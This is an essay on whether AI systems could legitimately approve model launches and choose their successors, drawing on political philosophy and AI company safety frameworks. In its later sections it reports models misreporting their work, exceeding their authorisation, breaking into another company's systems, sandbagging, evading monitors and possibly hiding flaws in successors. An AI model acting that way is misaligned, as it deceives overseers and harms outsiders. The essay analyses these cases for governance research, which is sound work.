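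The example shows less than it seems to, because the town council could give the engineer the appointment she lacks. An AI that seized control of launch decisions would commit the expert/boss fallacy, but one the public had appointed might not.

Estlund therefore also requires that a justification for giving someone authority be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He grants that some people know more than others about politics, but denies that anyone could identify them in a way that all reasonable people would have to accept. For instance, a reasonable person could suspect, without being able to prove it, that a group of highly educated voters shares biases nobody has detected. A person could have the same suspicion about an AI that a company trained, particularly about how much weight it gives to a death.

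Part of this objection is about accuracy, since nobody would suspect hidden bias in an AI that everyone knew was unbiased. But people like Ruth and Omar may still disagree about values, and no record of success can settle that disagreement. If Omar can reasonably reject the standard by which the AI counts as the better judge, its authority over him fails Estlund's test. The objection would no longer apply if the evidence of the AI's good moral judgment were so strong that nobody could reasonably doubt it. Estlund's reply is therefore strong against any AI that people are likely to have soon, but it doesn't rule out AI authority forever.

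A lot also depends on who counts as reasonable. If nearly everyone does, almost every arrangement will be unacceptable to some reasonable person, including one in which company executives decide. Among the procedures that all reasonable people could accept, Estlund wants the one most likely to get the right answer. He doesn't think fairness is enough. A coin toss, for example, is fair but would be a terrible way to decide on a launch.

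Two recent papers distinguish doing a task well from having authority over its purpose. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has specified the goal, and argues that this wouldn't settle which goals should govern. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems can take over much of the checking in a project, but people or institutions still have to authorise and revise its goals. Both papers clarify the claim, but neither can refute someone who rejects it. Yao stipulates that the AI has no authority over purposes, and Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, so someone who wants to give an AI that authority would reject their assumptions.

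### An equal say

Thomas Christiano defends democracy on different grounds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about how to organise the world they share, and each person tends to favour arrangements that suit their own interests and experience, often without noticing. If a few people decide for everyone, they will probably neglect some of the others, even if they mean well. The people without a say also have reason to feel that the deciders regard them as inferior. Giving everyone an equal say treats people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a democratic assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal when it makes law. Viehoff observes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that many people value an equal say even though it may not lead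 to the best decisions.

If an AI made the decisions, no citizen would have any say, so nobody could complain that the AI had ranked a neighbour's judgment above theirs. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. An AI might also give people's interests more equal weight than voters do.

One answer is that if a company's staff choose the values an AI learns, they have more say than everyone else, although their influence is harder to see than a vote. This is a good objection to letting an AI decide when one company has trained it alone. The objection would be weaker if a representative assembly had chosen the values, because people would have had an equal say once. The dispute would then be about how often they need to have a say again.

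A second answer is that people must be able to see that the AI treats them as equals. Rost points out that if the AI is far more capable than they are, they may be unable to tell, even when it does treat them as equals. This seems right for a ruler with broad discretion. The problem is smaller for a single launch decision, where the AI could publish the weight it gave to each death and each benefit, and anyone could check that a death in Lagos counted as much as one in London.

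Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Equality among the ruled doesn't answer this objection, since everyone could be equally at the AI's mercy. But the objection is to power that people can't check or take back, so it wouldn't apply in the same way to an AI that made launch decisions under a licence the public could really revoke. Pettit's argument supports keeping control over the AI more clearly than it supports having a person decide every launch.

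Donahue's own objection is that under AI rule, a people would lose the chance to build a record of moral achievement together. If a country abolishes a cruel practice because its citizens came to see that it was wrong, they have achieved something they wouldn't have achieved by obeying a machine. This objection holds even if the AI decides better, so it concerns legitimacy rather than accuracy. It is harder to say how much it should count. A public could achieve a great deal together in its schools, courts and hospitals while an AI decided which models to release. And if leaving those decisions to people leads to two extra dangerous releases in every thousand, the victims may not think that other people's moral growth was worth it.

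### Someone to answer for the decision

A person who approves a reckless launch can explain why, take the blame and lose their job. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they control its behaviour. But if the machine learns from experience, the operator and manufacturer may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them seems unfair. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

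*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the responsibility gap into four. Suppose an AI approves a model for launch and the model causes a disaster. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame, a moral accountability gap if nobody involved can explain the decision to the victims, and a public accountability gap if nobody involved can explain it to the public. There is an active responsibility gap if nobody saw preventing the disaster as their job before the launch.

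*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which gradually removed human review from automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

The law can close some of the gap in accountability by assigning liability. Air Canada's chatbot once told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after their trip, which the airline didn't allow. As Li and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. A legislature could likewise make AI companies liable for launches that an AI approved. Compensation means less after a disaster that kills many people or costs more than the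 company owns, but that is equally true if a person approved the launch.

An AI might be answerable in some ways. It can give reasons for its decisions, although they may not be the real ones. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation behind their answers. People can also remove an AI by switching it off or replacing it, which may be easier than removing a founder who controls a company's votes.

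An executive blamed for a bad decision can lose a job and a reputation, whereas a model may lose nothing by being deleted. One reason to want a decision-maker with something to lose is that fear of the consequences makes people careful, but that reason concerns accuracy, and a reliable AI wouldn't need the fear. The other reason is that victims have a claim against whoever chose to endanger them, and a guilty person's apology or punishment acknowledges that claim in a way that retraining a model doesn't. This second reason would hold even if the AI were perfectly reliable, though it won't persuade someone who values blame only for its effects.

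In *The threat of algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to public decisions that rely on algorithms. He worried that such decisions, even if they were better, would lose legitimacy if the people who live under them couldn't take part in them or understand the reasons for them. He considered resisting the algorithms, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for instance by helping people keep up with them. He doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

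The worry is weaker for a launch decision than for many others, because the evidence is the hard part to understand. Omar may not know how the AI reviewers arrived at 0.1%, but he can still explain that he would not accept that risk for a faster cure. Buijsman similarly proposes that, in high-stakes decisions generally, people may use a system they can't explain if they can explain the final decision without referring to it. Omar would struggle to do that if his only reason was that the AI recommended refusal.

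### The Non-Delegable Core

Zeynep Engin and David Hand turned the argument about answerability into a rule. In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), they argue that democratic legitimacy requires a core of government functions to remain under human authority, however capable AI becomes. They put four kinds of decision in that core: those that determine fundamental rights, those that use coercive power, those with irreversible consequences, and those that call for moral judgment in circumstances nobody could specify in advance. Releasing a model for download is irreversible, so it would belong in the core if a company's release counts as exercising governing authority.

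Engin and colleagues want a person to take part in making the decision, not just review the results afterwards, and they want the chain of authority to end with that person. If one AI system reviews another, the chain gets longer without reaching anyone who can bear responsibility. They also expect that the pressure to delegate will grow as AI improves, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right. Engin and Hand call this the accountability-capability paradox.

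The rule depends on the premise that authorisation is by its nature a relationship between people. Engin and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for this premise, but they do little to defend it against the view that a parliament could authorise an AI. They explain more persuasively why an AI can't bear responsibility than why it can't receive authority.

It is also unclear why a person has to take part in every decision. Engin and colleagues describe how ministers were traditionally personally responsible for every decision officials made under their authority, which must include thousands they never saw. If that was good enough, a chief executive could answer for launches that an AI approved. One difference is that officials are people, so the public can question and punish them as well as the minister. Another is that a minister could, at least in principle, understand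 an official's work. Engin and colleagues reject the idea that people decide just by writing the rules an AI follows. But on answerability, their argument mainly supports having a person who accepts responsibility and has the power to stop a launch. It gives less support to requiring that person to choose unaided or to make every decision.

### Machines and bureaucracies

Human institutions can be very hard to question too. Two officials may apply the same rule differently, and neither may be able to say why. A well-designed AI system could apply the rule the same way every time and record what it considered, and an auditor could rerun a case with one fact changed. Engin and colleagues call this the strongest objection to their view and concede that such systems can be more consistent and easier to inspect and contest. They call this answerability in a narrower sense, which covers only a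 system's outputs. They reply that these improvements affect what a system does but don't change who answers for it.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, also argues that bureaucracies are the right comparison. It points out that institutions rarely leave decisions about jobs, loans or university places to one person. They developed rules, explanations and appeals because individuals are inconsistent and hard to understand. It would therefore be odd to excuse a machine from giving reasons just because people are hard to understand too.

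They also distinguish decisions that are arbitrary because the decision-maker applies a rule inconsistently from decisions that are arbitrary because there is no good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but has no good reason for the rule. Automation helps with inconsistency but can't justify the rule. An AI that approved every model with a risk below 0.1% would treat all companies alike, but somebody would still have to justify the threshold.

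Automation can also make a decision harder to contest, because software may have no place for facts that its designers didn't anticipate. Barocas and colleagues describe a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human official who knew this could have seen what was wrong, but so could a modern AI system that reads free text. The example is therefore a criticism of rigid software, not of AI in general.

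Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error. The same chapter reports that, over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of flawed accounting software. Robodebt shows the danger of removing people from decisions, but people took part in all of the decisions against the postmasters. Those cases show that people can be legally responsible for a decision without questioning the software behind it.

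The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who assumes that human decisions are easy to contest. But someone still has to answer for a launch, because an auditor who can inspect the AI's reasoning perfectly may still find that nobody owes anything to the people the launch harmed. A company could reasonably want both an AI whose work outsiders can inspect and a person who answers for acting on that work.

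### Predicting what people would choose

An AI could avoid choosing its own values by predicting what people would choose after careful reflection. Keswani and colleagues imagine a doctor whose hospital requires that an AI allocate kidneys for transplant. The doctor can pick an AI that decides as the doctor would when calm and rested. On a larger scale, an AI could predict how a whole population would vote on a launch after hearing evidence for a month. How people would vote is a question of fact. If the AI predicted it correctly, the decision would match the public's considered values without anyone holding a vote, and accuracy would seem to be all that mattered.

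One reason for people to decide is that a vote gives them power over the result, while a prediction of their vote is only evidence of how they would use that power. Suppose a surgeon knows for certain that a patient who is awake would agree to an operation. The surgeon must still ask, because asking gives the patient the power to refuse. Operating without asking would wrong the patient, even though the prediction was right.

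This answer is weak when the people affected can't be asked. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what the patient would probably want, and nobody thinks they should wait for consent. Many of the people whom an AI disaster would harm are in a similar position. Some are children, some live in countries with no say over the company, and some aren't born yet. A vote would leave them out, but a prediction of what people would want could include them. People also vote in a hurry and on poor information, so a good prediction of their considered view might respect their values more than their actual votes would.

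There may also be no single fact for the AI to predict. The review *AI Has a Democracy Problem* criticises Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders for treating democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into policy, and argues that people form their preferences in the process of governing. If so, different processes may lead to different preferences. Suppose 60% of people would oppose a launch if the hearings began with the families of accident victims, but 60% would support it if the hearings began with patients waiting for a cure. The AI could predict both results correctly, but someone would still have to choose how to run the hearings.

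People may still disagree after reflection. If the AI predicts that Ruth will always vote to deploy and Omar will always vote to refuse, it needs a rule for combining their views. A simple majority would give a different answer from a rule that gave more weight to the people at greatest risk. Choosing between these rules is also a value judgment, although people might find it easier to agree on a rule for all launches than on the risk of a particular one.

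If people stopped voting because the AI was good at predicting votes, nobody could tell whether its predictions were still accurate, with no real votes to check them against. People might also get worse at deciding. Yao warns that each successful delegation can remove an occasion for people to practise the judgment they need to govern what they have delegated. Replacing votes with predictions would remove one of the main occasions for that practice.

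The defender of prediction could accept all of this and propose a compromise. People would agree on a procedure for hearings and a rule for combining votes. The AI would predict the result for each launch, the public would hold a real vote on one launch in ten, and any prediction would lapse if enough people demanded a vote. A predicted vote would still not be a real one, but people would have the power to refuse, which was the surgeon's reason for asking. They would lose the experience of deciding most launches themselves, and Donahue's argument about collective achievement is one of the few under which that loss matters much.

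### Who people think should decide

Experiments can show how much people care about who decides, though many can't separate concern about legitimacy from doubts about accuracy. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to judge political decisions in the European Union made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants tended to rate decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate. They saw the existing system, in which politicians decide alone, as the most open to citizens' participation, but rated joint decisions about as highly for their process and the quality of their results. Since participants also thought that AI alone would produce worse results, they may have objected to it partly because they expected it to make mistakes.

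*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reported two experiments in which people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank if the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or made its decisions easier to interpret. It seemed to come less from doubts about whether an AI could understand the parties than from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. This suggests that many people who object to AI judges do so because they expect them to be less accurate, and might change their minds if AI judges were shown to be better.

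Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about three AI systems, which they described as equally accurate. One couldn't explain its reasoning, one explained it accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one explained it accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine preferring the system that reasoned like a person. A statistically clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting, medical allocation and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants were least likely to prefer any of the systems for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

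They also answered more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants. More than half considered it essential or very desirable that people could adjust the AI's reasoning. When they ranked versions of the systems, their favourite was one that reasoned like a person, was easy to understand and let people modify it.

People therefore seem to care about more than accuracy when the stakes are high, although some participants may not have believed that the systems were equally accurate. Every decision-maker in the survey was an AI, so the results don't show whether people would prefer a human. To test that, an experiment would have to describe a human and an AI as equally accurate, check that participants believed it, and vary only which one decided. A harder test would describe the AI as more accurate and measure how many extra mistakes people would tolerate to keep a human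 in charge.

Findings like these matter in practice because, as Barocas and colleagues observe, people find ways to resist institutions they consider illegitimate, notably through the law. If the public refused to accept launches that an AI had approved, the arrangement would work badly, and even Arneson would have to count that against it. The findings also matter to Estlund's argument because they show which objections people have, though not whether those objections are reasonable.

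But these studies still measure only perceived legitimacy. A survey in 1850 would probably have found wide support for keeping women from voting, and that would not have made their exclusion legitimate. Similarly, a survey in which 90% of people preferred to have an AI decide would not give the AI the right to do so, because the respondents would have been asked for their opinion and not for their authorisation.

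## What is decided when a successor model is deployed?

To decide whether to launch a model, a company has to answer several questions, and AI reviewers might eventually answer some of them without human help. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good example because the company published much of its reasoning. Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking.

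### The questions in one launch

Whether Astra had reached the threshold was mainly a question of fact, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than Sol. In a trial led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running the browser.

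How well the safeguards worked was also a question of fact. OpenAI tried to trick both models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI added other layers of protection, such as monitors that can stop a task, and concluded that together they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which depends on a value judgment about what counts as sufficient.

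OpenAI also decided who would bear the burden of its caution. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work defending computer systems. It first offered the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Wider access would have helped more defenders find flaws but also given attackers more chances to get in.

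Most launches of a powerful model raise similar questions:

| Question | Kind | What AI reviewers can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Factual | Run the tests and look for abilities they missed |
| How well do the safeguards work? | Factual | Attack them and measure how often they fail |
| How likely is severe harm with the safeguards in place? | Factual | Estimate the probability and its uncertainty |
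| Is the testing sufficient? | Mixed | Predict what more testing would find and how long it would take |
| Does the model behave well enough? | Mixed | Measure how often it misbehaves and what stricter training would cost |
| Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Normative | Forecast the benefits and show how the answer depends on the weights |
| Who may be exposed to the risk? | Normative | Identify who would gain and who could be harmed |
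| What is delay worth? | Normative | Estimate what a delay would prevent and what it would cost |

The table simplifies, because defining a capability threshold already involves choosing which abilities matter. But the same division exists outside AI. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management separates risk analysis, which estimates consequences and likelihoods, from risk evaluation, which determines whether a risk is acceptable. Organisations are supposed to set the criteria for acceptability before either stage.

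AI reviewers can predict the effects of delaying a launch, but their predictions don't settle whether to delay, because that also depends on how bad a disaster would be relative to the benefit of launching. Suppose Ruth considers a disaster 500 times as bad as the launch is good, and Omar considers it 5,000 times as bad. The chance of disaster is 0.015%, low enough for both of them to approve the launch, and three more months of safety work would cut it to 0.005%. Ruth would give up at most about 5% of the launch's benefit for that reduction, while Omar would give up as much as 50%. If the reviewers correctly predict that the delay would lose 10% of the benefit, Ruth should launch now and Omar should wait.

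The same difference affects whether the testing is sufficient. Reviewers might predict that another month of tests has a 2% chance of revealing a serious flaw. That chance could be high enough for Omar to want the tests, but not for Ruth.

Some mixed questions are hard because the threshold is unclear. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold. People who disagreed about the threshold could still agree on this precaution.

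Anthropic has since revised the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July 2026 the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. AI reviewers could measure both effects, but they could not determine from the measurements which should trigger a precaution.

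### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, separates facts from values more explicitly than most. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. The factual part of each report covers the kinds of catastrophe the company considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards. A risk analysis section then estimates the risk that remains from each threat and overall. It ends with a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic says whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

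The company's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment that depends on it may go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

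If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The extra approval is a sensible check on a company's interest in marginal reasoning. But the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide, responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret it. The officer may therefore judge whether marginal risk has played a "major" role.

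Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The published justification for a launch may therefore be split between a Risk Report from months earlier and a shorter document about the new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant deployment decisions.

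Outside experts can criticise a Risk Report but can't veto it. Anthropic must commission an external review if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It gives reviewers 30 days to comment, and doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and trust consider the report. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

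### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, divides the work differently. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections. A model at the "high" capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development.

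These rules may soon change. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices meet Californian and European law, but said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it began rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reached one of the company's capability thresholds could go on general release only after a corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

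Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave the final decision to their own employees or board members. The most important difference is the question those people have to answer. Anthropic's leaders have to explain why the benefits justify the risk, so an outsider can disagree with their reasons. OpenAI's advisory group considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, and Google DeepMind's committee considers whether a safety case is adequate. Answering either of these questions also requires a view on how much risk is too much, though both sound more technical. Anthropic also names the two officers who decide, which makes it easier to know who should be held accountable for a mistake.

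AI reviewers could write most of a Risk Report without any change to these procedures, though the chief executive's approval might then involve little real judgment.

### Before the public launch

A company can deploy a successor internally long before its public launch, and this internal deployment can also harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no more say over that test than the public has over a launch. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that many of the known incidents of this kind at OpenAI involved models it had never planned to release.

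OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model of this kind must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and that a period of restricted use comes before wider use as a coding agent. Monitors watch everything the model does with software tools and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. The company describes these checks in some detail but doesn't say who decides that a model has passed them or who ends the restricted period.

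Anthropic commits to more disclosure, though mostly after the fact. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If it uses such a model between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it decided to do so and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Its reports also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

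If legitimacy requires people to decide whether a successor takes over, they have to decide before it starts work inside the company, when there is less evidence about it and usually less publicity. Suppose a successor has spent two months writing its company's training code when the chief executive refuses to release the successor to the public. The refusal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't undo the successor's work on the next model, and the company may by then depend on the successor to finish that model.

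### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

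Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users.

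OpenAI decided how persistent the model should be on behalf of people with different interests. A user who wants a report finished overnight may prefer a persistent agent, while the owner of a website that the agent might enter without permission has reason to prefer one that gives up sooner. AI reviewers could have counted how often the model exceeded its instructions and how often it gave up, but they could not have determined the right balance from those counts.

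The public account attributes the decision only to "the company". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders would have decided after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but Jain's published remarks don't confirm that this happened or identify who could have overruled the safety team. They also contain no figures for the two faults. The remarks concern only the public launch, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model.

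OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the benefits this time. Outsiders can't tell which without figures for GPT-6.1.

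The episode does show that people at an AI company can refuse a launch even when refusing has drawbacks. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. The episode is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a risk that falls only on outsiders, because customers also dislike an agent that misreports its work. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that slightly raised the chance of an attack on people who had never used it.

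### When a model helps judge its successor

All of these procedures depend on evidence, and a model may have helped produce the evidence about its own successor. It may have written the successor's training code, designed the safety tests or graded the answers. Anthropic lists in its policy the danger that an AI system a company uses widely could manipulate how its successors are trained and deployed, as well as the evidence about whether they are safe.

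There is some evidence that current models could do part of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when researchers told it to, and could sometimes get past the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results don't show that Astra does either by choice. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But the newsletter Transformer points out that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when it is being tested, so it might behave well only during tests.

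Using more AI reviewers can help, but it doesn't always. Suppose one successor in ten has a hidden flaw, and an honest reviewer catches 90% of flawed models and passes every sound one. If a successor passes one honest review, the chance it is flawed falls from 10% to about 1.1%. Passing a second honest review, independent of the first, would reduce it to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that a flawed successor has a one in five chance of having inherited its flaw from the model that reviews it, and that in those cases the reviewer always hides the flaw. If the successor passes one review, the chance that it is flawed is about 3%. Passing a second review by another copy of the same model reduces that chance only to about 2.3%, and passing a thousand more would leave it at about 2.2%. Passing a single review by an honest model from an unrelated developer would instead reduce it from 3% to about 0.3%.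 The numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's origin matters more than the number of reviewers. Models from different developers may also share flaws if they learned from similar data or from each other's outputs.

Anthropic recommends that companies treat such evidence with great suspicion once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments. It wants developers to consider carefully whether a model has tampered with key evidence, limit what any one model can change, and show that their models cannot or will not commit sabotage unnoticed. It also plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. That would help a company find problems in far more records than people could read, but the company would need a way to check the AI doing the search.

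These are all reasons to distrust the evidence, so they concern accuracy. The same is true of the worry that a model has an interest in the result, for instance because it favours successors that resemble it. Courts don't let judges hear their own cases, mainly because judges may be biased and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

### May one generation of AI choose the next?

Suppose a company's present model can reliably identify which of three candidate successors is the most capable and the least likely to cause harm. The company should believe that assessment, but somebody must still decide whether to replace the present model at all, how much risk the replacement is worth, and who should face that risk.

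Deploying a successor also differs from other launches because the new model takes over its predecessor's work, which may include advising people on the next launch. If each model also had the authority to approve its replacement, people could approve the first model and never make another such decision. Their influence over the tenth model would then depend on nine decisions made by earlier models.

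One danger is that the standard changes gradually. Suppose the first model weighs a disaster as Omar does, at 5,000 times the benefit, and each model accepts a successor whose weight is up to 10% lower than its own. If every successor's weight is the full 10% lower, the sixteenth successor weighs a disaster at only about 930 times the benefit. It would approve a launch with a 0.1% chance of disaster, which Omar would refuse, even though no model in the series had approved a large change.

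This is still a problem of accuracy, because the later models no longer apply Omar's standard correctly. The company could prevent it by having each model compare its successor with the original standard instead of with the model itself. A reliable AI could make that comparison.

Another objection is that authority to make a decision doesn't normally include the right to give that authority to someone else. If a public let one model approve launches within certain limits, it would not have agreed to let that model appoint another with the same powers. This is a reason to ask the public again, even if the new model is better. The objection fails if the public explicitly gave the first model the power to appoint another.

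The trustees of many charities choose their own successors, and few people think this makes the charities illegitimate. But the trustees must pursue purposes that someone else set, and a court or regulator can remove them if they don't. AI models could choose their successors under similar conditions. People would set the standard for every successor, the current model would choose among the candidates that met it, and people could stop the succession at any time.

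That arrangement would be easiest to defend for minor updates, such as a faster version of a model with the same abilities and users. It is harder to defend for a successor that brings a new kind of danger, because the people who set the standard never considered whether to accept that danger. Such a successor could expose millions of strangers to a disaster, while a charity's trustees can waste its money but usually can't cause harm on that scale.

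A fixed standard also has a drawback. If every model judged its successor by the weights people gave to risks and benefits in 2026, the standard would never drift, but people in 2046 might no longer accept it. They might be less willing to risk a disaster, or care more about a disease that a new model could cure. An AI could detect that their values had changed and recommend a new standard. But if it adopted that standard without asking them, it would be choosing how all later models judged people's safety, however well it understood their values.

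## What is decided when an AI system is given more autonomy?

A company can give an AI system more autonomy by changing a line in a settings file, whereas a successor model launches on a particular day and somebody has to approve the launch. The settings change may matter as much as a launch, because it is a form of delegation, in which one decision replaces many later ones. Suppose an engineer approves about fifty of an agent's requests to use the internet each day. If a manager then lets the agent use the internet freely, that one decision replaces more than 10,000 a year, and the manager hasn't seen any of the requests.

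Organisations couldn't work without standing permissions of this kind. An employee with a company card doesn't ask before buying each train ticket. But whoever issued the card decided how much the employee could spend without asking, and accepted that some of the money might be wasted. People who give an AI system more autonomy make similar choices, and the mistakes they risk may harm people outside the company.

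### Levels of automation

Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI-led research uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI made a more detailed list of over sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
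|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Occasionally looks things up, helps brainstorm or polishes text | The same work as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the choices and put the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve the result |
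| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

People give up the most choices between levels 3 and 4. If an experiment involves forty small choices, such as which data to leave out, a person makes them at level 3. At level 4 the AI makes most of them, and the person approves the finished experiment. At level 5 even that approval may disappear, and Mint explains that an AI could find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

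These levels describe who does the work, not what the AI has permission to do. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a paper on automating science, separates the two. On its scale, AI can carry out substantial parts of a research project while people keep the authority to check and accept the results. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report permissions separately, including how much computing power agents may use on experiments without approval. They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could influence how a successor is trained and tested. Both might work at level 5, but wrongly trusting the second could do far more damage.

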